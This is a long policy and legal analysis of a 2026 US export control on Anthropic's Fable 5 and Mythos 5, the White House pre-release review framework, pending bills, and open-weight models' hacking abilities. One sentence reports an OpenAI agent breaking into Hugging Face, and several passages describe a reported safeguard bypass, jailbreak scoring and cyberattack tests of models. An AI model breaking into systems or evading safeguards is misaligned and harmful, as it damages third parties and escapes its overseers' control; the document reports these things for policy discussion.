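Amazon told Anthropic about the bypass soon after finding it. On 11 June its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan. The officials suggested that he speak to Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy did so the same day and stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies. Politico's source said instead that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. At least five other companies also called officials that Thursday or Friday, according to Axios.

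Amazon had several commercial interests in the outcome. It had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more. It also supplied Anthropic with computing power, and Anthropic had promised to spend $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services (The Next Web's *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (2026)). Amazon sold its cloud customers access to Anthropic's models, but also competed with those models through its own Nova models.

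Most of these interests gave Amazon a reason to keep Fable 5 on sale. It could have gained something as a competitor, but probably much less than it could have lost as an investor and supplier. No report shows that Jassy asked for an export control or expected one. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details.

Officials' use of the warning is easier to criticise than Amazon's motives. Amazon, which has several financial ties to Anthropic, supplied the evidence, and Anthropic had to respond within hours without knowing for certain which findings the government was relying on. The NSA's check was a useful safeguard against a mistaken or self-interested report. But if officials had sent Anthropic the evidence in writing before acting, it could have tested Amazon's claims against other models within days, as it later did.

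### Back online in stages

Anthropic's technical staff reached Washington that weekend and met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. Press reports said officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think are impossible to build with current methods.

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The representatives asked what evidence he had, whether other models could do the same things, and who would decide when Anthropic had done enough. In his letter of 12 June, Lutnick had explained how to apply for a licence but not what would persuade the government to drop the requirement.

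Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. He wrote that the talks had brought "significant progress" and that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The annex covered more than 100 American institutions, including companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and the licence requirement for Fable 5 stayed in place (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*). On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

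Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day, though it was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5. The table lists what the company announced.

| Subject | What Anthropic did or promised |
|---|---|
| The bypass | Trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases |
| Early access | Designated government partners can test major new models and their safeguards before broad release |
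| Information | Faster notice of serious jailbreaks and misuse, and threat reports before publication |
| Research | Dedicated staff and a significant amount of computing power for joint work with the government |
| Monitoring | A team to watch for reports of important jailbreaks around the clock |
| Common standards | Work on a voluntary security standard for all leading developers, and on a way to score how serious a jailbreak is |

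Anthropic was drafting the scoring method with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on at least the first criterion. If officials had agreed on such a scale beforehand, the two sides would have been arguing on 12 June about a rating they could both test.

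Only the classifier repaired the reported fault, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The other promises were about later models and Anthropic's general relationship with the government. Some continued work that had begun before June, and there is no public evidence that officials demanded any particular one. But Anthropic would have found even a reasonable request hard to refuse, because it was negotiating while its best products were offline and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the threat of another shutdown could have spoiled the share sale.

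CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Lutnick said only that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*). If Anthropic described CAISI's view accurately, the government's own testers thought well of the old safeguards, which had alarmed officials on 12 June. The new classifier gave officials a reason to lift the control, but CAISI's view makes it harder to see why they could not have left Fable 5 running while Anthropic built the classifier.

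### The legal grounds

According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA covers emerging technologies essential to national security, and section 744.22(b) of the EAR, the military-intelligence rule, lets BIS impose a licence requirement by letter. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the ECRA power before (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)).

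Section 4817 expressly allows interim controls "by informing a person that a license is required", but only for technology that the government has identified under an earlier part of the section, according to the text on govinfo. A regular interagency process that includes the Defense, Energy and State departments identifies the technology (U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*). The law also provides for public notice and comment. Kessler told the House that the Anthropic controls had gone through no interagency review and did not need one. In 2018, BIS invited comments on a list of possible emerging technologies that included machine learning. The government might reply that it had identified AI earlier, but listing a technology as a candidate falls short of identifying it.

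Section 744.22(b) lacks that condition and depends only on BIS's judgment of the risk. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give that judgment some factual basis, but says nobody had previously used the rule to justify a licence requirement for every foreign person worldwide. The government can defend the wide scope, because a Chinese intelligence officer could open an account through a front company in Europe. The defence is much weaker for Anthropic's foreign engineers in California, whom the company could supervise.

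Both grounds also assume that the models count as technology under the EAR, which is doubtful because the letter named no item that the models help to develop, produce or use. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown traces that wording to at least 1996, long before anyone was thinking of AI models of this kind.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers three things the government might be controlling. Model weights fit the law best, since whoever has them has the technology itself. But Fable 5's weights never left the servers it ran on, so a control on weights would have affected some Anthropic employees and hardly any customers. A model's answers might count as technology if they contained information needed for controlled hacking tools. That would justify restricting dangerous answers, but it would justify banning all foreign use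 only if the safeguards could not block those answers. The third is access to the running model, which is what the letter restricted.

### Whether using a model is an export

BIS's long-held position that remote use is not an export rested on three advisory opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014. They were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick wrote his letter, and companies had relied on them for years, according to Mayer Brown.

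Users of Fable 5 send it questions and get answers without seeing its weights, design or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it a "considerable stretch" to call this a release of the model's technology. The essay cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. It also compares the model to object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes even though engineers can sometimes reverse-engineer the source code from it.

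The government's best reply is that a developer can distil a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself had accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models this way. Distillation can transfer much of what a model knows without anyone seeing the weights, so the comparison with object code does not fully answer this point. But distillation requires far more answers than most customers ask for. The argument could support limits on very heavy use, or on accounts that appear to be distilling a model, but it does little to explain why a single question from a Canadian programmer should need a licence.

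Congress had been working to close the same gap. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, whose supporters were mainly worried about Chinese companies renting advanced chips abroad. Rozenshtein says the House thought a new law was necessary because export controls had not traditionally covered foreign use of American online software. The bill is useful evidence of how lawmakers understood the existing law, but it isn't conclusive, because only one chamber had voted and Congress sometimes legislates to remove a doubt.

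Lawyers disagreed about how a court would rule. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", although he was writing before the letter's text became public. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Fortune that it was on "very shaky legal ground". He also raised the First Amendment, because courts in the 1990s had treated published encryption code as speech. That comparison helps Anthropic only a little, because the company had not published the models' code or given it to customers. Under the statute and the regulations, the objection to controlling ordinary use looks stronger than the government's case.

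### The customer's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington and asked the judge to cancel the order (*Legion LegalTech v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225). Its product depended on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. The company described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026)).

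Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion also argued that the models' answers were "informational materials", which a separate law on emergency economic powers protects from government restriction. This second argument was less direct because Commerce had not relied on that law.

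Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, and no judge ruled on either argument. Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said that every company building on American AI still faced the same threat of disruption (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026)). Anthropic was not a party to the case. It was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts, and it could probably restore access sooner by negotiating than by suing. A control that lasts less than three weeks can easily end before a court decides whether it was lawful, so Commerce could use the same legal theory again.

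Kessler told the House that the temporary restrictions were a step towards objective standards for reviewing advanced models across the government, according to *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026). But he said he did not think more regulation meant more national security. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under George W. Bush, called the administration's approach ad hoc and transactional. He pointed out that the same bureau was allowing sales of powerful AI chips to China in return for a share of the revenue.

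### Shut down in under five hours

Judged by compliance alone, enforcement went very well. Anthropic complied less than five hours after the letter arrived, and Commerce did not need to inspect anything. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told the House that BIS had 299 enforcement positions to cover all the products it controlled. BIS struggled to track chips through brokers and shell companies. A closed model, by contrast, runs on servers that its developer or a few cloud partners control. The developer can cut off every user at once, and it has strong reason to obey when the government can prosecute it.

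The control did a poor job of separating foreigners from Americans. An online service may know a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, but none of these establishes citizenship. A French student in Boston and an American student in Paris would both have been easy to misclassify, and every such mistake might have been a violation. Anthropic could have asked for passports or residence permits, as some banks do, but it could not have built and tested such a system in one afternoon for a product that it said hundreds of millions of people used.

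So the letter cut off the people it was supposed to leave alone. American customers lost both models, as did security teams that were using Mythos 5 to repair software. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing them. The letter also barred some of the Anthropic researchers who might have helped fix the fault, and when they were exempted two weeks later, the exemption covered only Mythos 5. Foreign intelligence services lost access too, but they could still use the other models that had found the same flaws.

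The letter of 26 June avoided the problem of nationality by approving whole organisations, including their foreign employees. Anthropic could check about 100 institutions against a list, and each already knew who worked for it. That approach suited Mythos 5, which already had few users, but Anthropic could not offer Fable 5 to the general public on the same terms. When Commerce released Fable 5, it dropped the nationality test and accepted a classifier that screens every user's requests.

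## July to December 2026: government review of each frontier release

Ten days before the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to show the government their most capable models before release. Participation was voluntary, and the order included a disclaimer that it created no licence of any kind. After the letter, developers knew that officials could take a model off the market in an afternoon, which made the invitation harder to decline.

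### The order of 2 June

Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects", reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The May draft gave officials up to 90 days with each model. Companies argued that this would slow their releases (EDUCAUSE, *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*), and the final order allowed 30 days.

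The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

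The 30-day review comes before the developer gives the model to selected partners, so the public may wait longer than 30 days. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 spent 13 days with selected partners before its general release. With a full 30-day review before a partner stage of that length, the public would wait about six weeks. OpenAI released its next major model eight weeks after GPT-5.6, so a six-week wait could use up much of the time in which a model is its developer's best product.

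Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials cannot use the section as legal authority for a licence, but they keep their powers under other laws, which another clause expressly preserves. Commerce could therefore send Anthropic its letter under export law without breaching the order.

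Voluntary testing predated the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give a Commerce agency access to major models before release. The order added the classified threshold, gave the NSA a leading role and gave officials a say in who gets a model first. The Research Service also saw a risk in the government holding sensitive details of many models, because hackers would want to steal those details.

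### OpenAI's limited release

The framework was still unfinished when officials first intervened before a launch. Two White House offices, one for cyber security and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios' source said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model on 24 June with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

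OpenAI began the limited release on 26 June with around 20 companies. Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", Quartz (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* said more cautiously that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. It also said this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems.

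OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. In tests on the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a full working attack by itself. OpenAI had also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single A100 chip to search for ways around the model's safeguards. These findings made the model look less dangerous, but officials had good reason to want to check them rather than rely solely on the company about to launch it.

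CAISI, Commerce's testing centre, ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that OpenAI had a "green light" for a wide release, and the company launched the model two days later. According to Fortune (2026), Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks.

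A White House official denied that the government had cleared anything. In a statement added to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), the official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model and to whom.

The Anthropic letter's influence on OpenAI is uncertain. OpenAI was already working with officials on the release before Anthropic shut its models down, and it described its own case as voluntary. But two weeks after seeing what had happened to its closest competitor, it accepted restrictions it openly disliked. The letter could have affected OpenAI's decision without a direct threat from officials, and Kessler's July remark about BIS's other "tools" suggests that officials knew this.

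### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials presented the final version to invited companies the next day but did not let them photograph or scan it, so the companies had to rely on memory.

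Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people at those meetings, quoted in Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it defines neither condition clearly. It excludes open models. During a review, the developer's model stays in a high-security environment, only some employees can use it, and logs record who does. Officials from several agencies carry out the review, and they asked companies to submit nearly finished versions.

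Participants still did not know exactly whom to contact, who would examine their models or who would choose the early users. It was also unclear whether foreign governments could be trusted partners. *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) cites one person who told Axios that officials in effect expected a company to know when it was making a new frontier model. That may work for the three or four laboratories that talk to the White House every week, but a smaller company approaching the frontier for the first time would find it much harder.

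The framework also had no process for publicly reporting harm that a model causes before its release. This omission drew more criticism after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

Protect Democracy, a legal advocacy group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and went to court. On 30 October the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the government's index lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.

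The government withheld that document under three exemptions, including the one for classified information. In August, however, a White House official had defended the secrecy to Axios, saying officials did not have to broadcast things just because they were unclassified. Another of the exemptions protects internal government discussions, which is hard to apply to a finished document that officials had already shown to outside companies.

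Officials have a reasonable case for keeping the hacking test secret, because a developer who knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it, much as Nvidia designed chips to fall just below published limits. That reasoning does not justify withholding the name of the office a developer should contact, the deadline for a reply or the criteria for choosing partners.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

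The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". The think tank is close to the Democrats, but Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours free markets, also told Semafor that officials were building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

The White House is right about the formal position, since no law required OpenAI to wait for approval and it could have launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June without breaking any known order. In practice, the process closely resembled licensing. Officials tested the model and influenced who could use it, and OpenAI waited until they were satisfied. The company had little way of knowing how Commerce would respond if it refused.

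A formal licence application might have protected OpenAI better, because BIS has to meet deadlines and give reasons for a refusal. Under the June order, access lasts up to 30 days, but there is no set procedure if officials still have concerns after that. A company can legally release the model, but it has no assurance that it won't receive a letter afterwards.

The Center for American Progress also warns that officials could secretly give one political party early access to a model and exclude the other. Nobody has reported this happening, and the think tank accepts that the June action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. The process still has a weakness, because outsiders cannot check how officials choose partners.

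### Releases after July

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, also went through government review. The process was voluntary, but "we of course did it," Altman said in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under OpenAI's own rules, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

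OpenAI released Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations and planned to offer it to paying customers within days. This resembled the GPT-5.6 release, but no public report says the government asked for the limit on Astra. OpenAI had its own reasons to restrict access to such a dangerous model at first. It also held back a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* describes that delay as the company's choice.

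As of early December 2026, GPT-5.6 was the last release publicly known to have been delayed at the government's request, and only one letter restricting an AI model had become public. But further letters could have stayed private, and a developer that expects an objection may change its plans before officials raise one. The public record is therefore consistent with a government that rarely intervened, or with one that rarely needed to because developers anticipated its objections.

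### Who gains from unequal treatment

When officials stop one company's model, competitors with similar models can win its customers. Businesses build their software around a particular model, and switching back takes time and money, so the loss can continue after the model returns. This mattered in June because other developers kept selling models that, according to Anthropic, could write the same attack code as Fable 5.

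OpenAI was the most obvious beneficiary, but the government also limited OpenAI's new model, for 13 days, and Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout. So the effect was probably much smaller than AMD's loss of Huawei's laptop business to Intel.

Approved-partner lists, by contrast, give some customers access before others. The security case for them is strong, because if a model can find unknown flaws, maintainers of widely used software should have time to repair them before hackers get the same tool. Trump also told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such tools, but a list of 20 companies cannot include many of them.

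But GPT-5.6 was also a general programming tool, so its first users gained about two weeks' lead over competitors in ordinary work. Large companies are more likely to get early access because developers and officials already know them. Amazon could gain from both using the model and supplying it, since some partners reportedly got access through its cloud service. Allowing early users to use the model only for security work would preserve most of the benefit to defenders and reduce the commercial advantage, but the developer would have to monitor how partners used it.

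Secrecy about the framework also favours established developers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials mostly left smaller and open-source companies out of the August meetings, and that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the text. The large laboratories bear most of the burden of review, which partly offsets their advantage. But they can afford secure facilities and staff in Washington, and they know roughly what officials want before they finish a model, while a smaller rival may find out only after it has paid to develop one.

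The exemption for open models also treats companies unequally. An American company that lets anyone download its model can avoid the review, while one that keeps its model on its own servers is expected to take part, even though it can still add safeguards or switch the model off.

### The question of retaliation

Anthropic got a legal order in June with 90 minutes' warning, while OpenAI got a request, meetings and a limited launch. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon made this unequal treatment look more suspicious, as did OpenAI's contract to supply the Pentagon's classified systems.

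The evidence for retaliation is circumstantial. It consists mainly of this difference in treatment, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's public delight at the export control, and a federal judge's finding that the Pentagon's own measures were unlawful. No published document or named witness shows that Commerce acted because of the Pentagon dispute.

The difference also has other possible explanations. OpenAI's model was not yet on sale, and the company agreed to wait, while Anthropic's was already public and its chief executive declined to withdraw it at once. If officials had wanted only to punish Anthropic, they would have had little reason to restrict OpenAI two weeks later or to lift the Anthropic controls after 18 days. Internal messages could settle the question, as could a case where officials learned of a similar fault in a favoured company's model and did nothing, but neither has become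 public.

### What the companies asked for

The leading developers influenced the rules they would have to follow. The review period was shortened after pressure from industry, and three laboratories edited the draft framework. Some of this was useful, because officials who have never released a model may not know which conditions are workable. But the public cannot tell technical corrections from favours, because it cannot see what the companies changed.

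Anthropic also wrote its own bill, and on 16 October Politico published a confidential draft that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

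Under the draft, the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. After June, Anthropic had an obvious interest in such a rule, and Amazon's report about Fable 5 would almost certainly not have met that standard. A court hearing would protect any developer from a hasty or vindictive order. But by the time officials can prove that a catastrophe is imminent, it may be too late to prevent it.

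### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress had made three larger proposals by early December, but none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The table compares them with Anthropic's draft.

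| Proposal | Main check on developers | Power to block a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Yes |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Approval before release | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for harm to third parties | Yes, and officials could limit how fast capabilities grow |
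| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators, who would need no licence | Only after proving imminent catastrophic risk to a court |

Published criteria would do the most to fix the faults of the June letter, since Anthropic did not know what would satisfy officials. The FRONTIER Act looks weak on this point, because a regulator that can block models but has no binding safety standard could leave developers guessing what counts as dangerous. Trahan does want civilian control of AI oversight, as Fortune reported in August, whereas the executive order lets the NSA director decide which models are covered.

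The MONITOR Act comes closest to an ordinary licence. It would require every developer of an advanced model to get approval, which would treat them more equally than private letters do. But it would need a deadline for decisions, because officials can favour one firm by leaving another's application unanswered, as AMD's application to supply Huawei shows. The SAFE AI Act would put evaluators where they could see a problem before a launch, which might reduce the need for sudden orders. But most of it would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, companies would depend on the present arrangements until mid-2028.

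A company also needs a way to challenge a decision before the commercial damage is done. Anthropic's draft offers the most protection but is slower. The Center for American Progress wants judicial review of any restriction, whatever legal power officials use, and perhaps a congressional override. Congress could combine these ideas by letting officials block a model for a few days, then requiring them to persuade a judge, with classified evidence if necessary, before extending the order. Officials could then immediately pause a model with a faulty safeguard, without leaving the company to negotiate for weeks with its product offline.

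Licensing a model also raises constitutional questions that the encryption cases never settled. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal analysis of ways to constrain dangerous AI, urges the government to address questions about expressive software and machine speech before it acts. A company would have a stronger free-speech claim if officials used the approval process to influence a model's political answers than if they asked the company to block hacking instructions.

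### The cryptography request

In December the government turned its attention from releases to research. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The NSA had similarly sought to review academic papers before publication in the 1970s.

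On 5 December the two companies published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government before publishing, and did not name the algorithms or release their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected. Both companies planned to finish moving to those standards in the first half of 2027.

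The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but the statement did not announce a pause. Britain's cyber security agency confirmed that the discovery was genuine and concerned algorithms currently in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

A short period of secrecy makes sense, because replacing encryption across banks, phones and government networks takes years, and publishing an attack would help criminals immediately. An indefinite pause is harder to justify, because two companies found weaknesses independently and a third could do the same, perhaps in a country that would not tell anyone. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser made a similar argument in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), supporting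 careful disclosure but opposing a slowdown in research.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest, since it protects American communications and breaks foreign ones. A weakness known only to the agency and two companies could be valuable to it while foreign governments keep using the affected algorithms. If the companies refused to cooperate, Commerce might be able to require a licence before they shared the methods with foreign employees. Export rules generally exempt research intended for publication, but the companies have chosen to keep these methods secret, which probably weakens their claim to that exemption.

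## Foreign and open-weight rivals, 2025 to 2026

American officials can put pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI because both companies are in San Francisco, but they have much less influence over Moonshot AI in Beijing, which lets anyone download its models' weights. US licensing can withhold a capability only until a developer outside US control releases something as good. By most measures in 2026, that delay was between two and seven months.

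### How far behind open models are

Researchers measure the gap by giving open and closed models the same tests and finding the earliest closed model that scored as well as a new open one. The lag is the time between the two releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses this method with a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November.

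By 3 December the same lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out. The first figure measures how long Fable 5.1 stayed ahead of every open model, and the second how dated the best free alternative had become. The best closed model on 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects similar estimates, including a separate one for hacking ability, the skill that prompted the June letter. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, mainly with 70 short tasks ranging from novice to expert level. In December, AISI published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) on the same subject.

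| Published | Ability tested | Source | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General | Epoch AI | about 3 months |
| May 2026 | General | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Hacking | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Hacking | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | General | Raschka | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| December 2026 | Hacking | AISI | about 5 months |

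AISI found that open models trailed closed ones in hacking by 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The gap had narrowed by mid-2026 and has since stayed about the same as both kinds of model have improved.

These figures may overstate the abilities of open models. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 sets of tests and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months where the questions were public, but by 8 to 10 months where they were private. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and the score then overstates how well the model can handle new problems. However, AISI thinks its own figures slightly underestimate open models, because it made little effort to get the best performance from them.

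All these comparisons use closed models that customers could buy. A laboratory may have had a better unreleased model for months, so the gap between the best American model and the best open model is probably wider than these comparisons suggest.

### The British and American tests of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the model and published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July.

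ExploitBench tests a model on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model earns credit for each stage of turning a flaw into an attack, from crashing the program to running the attacker's own code. K3 scored 32%, and the previous best open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 24%. Leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

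K3 earned its credit in the earlier stages. It never managed to run an attacker's code, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The sample is large enough for that result to be informative, because a model with just a 7% chance on each flaw would succeed at least once about 95% of the time.

The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so six and seven times. With so few attempts, K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so the average number of steps is a better comparison.

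The network was easier to attack than a well-run real one, because nobody was defending it and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers also switched off the safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. An ordinary criminal might therefore have got more help from K3 than from a stronger American model whose safeguards blocked the attacks.

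### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, that summer. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage cyberattacks, and it completed three at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

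Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Firefox's developers had published in the browser's source code but not yet sent to users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to build attacks on six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. This is easier than finding an unknown flaw, because a published fix shows an attacker where to look, but criminals can read the same fixes.

Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) also concluded, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that the open model GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if people think open models are dangerous, but its estimate of the lag is close to those of AISI and Epoch AI.

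Moonshot said in October that it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). AISI still found that the model performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones. Neither model completed the hardest network. Either Moonshot's changes had little effect or the original version was even better at hacking, and only Moonshot can compare the two versions.

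### How much time a licence can buy

Mythos 5 was one of the two models in Commerce's letter, so AISI's comparison allows a rough calculation. Let *S* be the day a control starts, *E* the day an uncontrolled equivalent appears, and *D* the day the people it is meant to exclude get hold of the controlled model itself, through theft or diversion. The control then buys

*T* = min(*E*, *D*) − *S*.

Commerce sent its letter on 12 June, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. If Commerce had never lifted the requirement, and nobody had stolen or diverted Mythos 5, the delay would have been 145 days. The requirement actually lasted 18 days, about an eighth of that time.

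Diversion would shorten the delay. If a foreign service had stolen the weights on day 60, the control would have delayed that service by 60 days, however long the letter stayed in force. Officials do not know in advance when a theft will happen, so they have to use probabilities. A steady 10% chance of theft each month reduces the expected delay from 4.8 months to 3.7, and a 30% chance reduces it to 2.3.

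How much time the letter gained also depends on which capability officials want to withhold. It gained none for the ability to find the flaws in Amazon's report, because the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could already find them. The letter might have gained more than 145 days for the ability to find unknown flaws in real software, because AISI's simulated networks do not fully test that skill.

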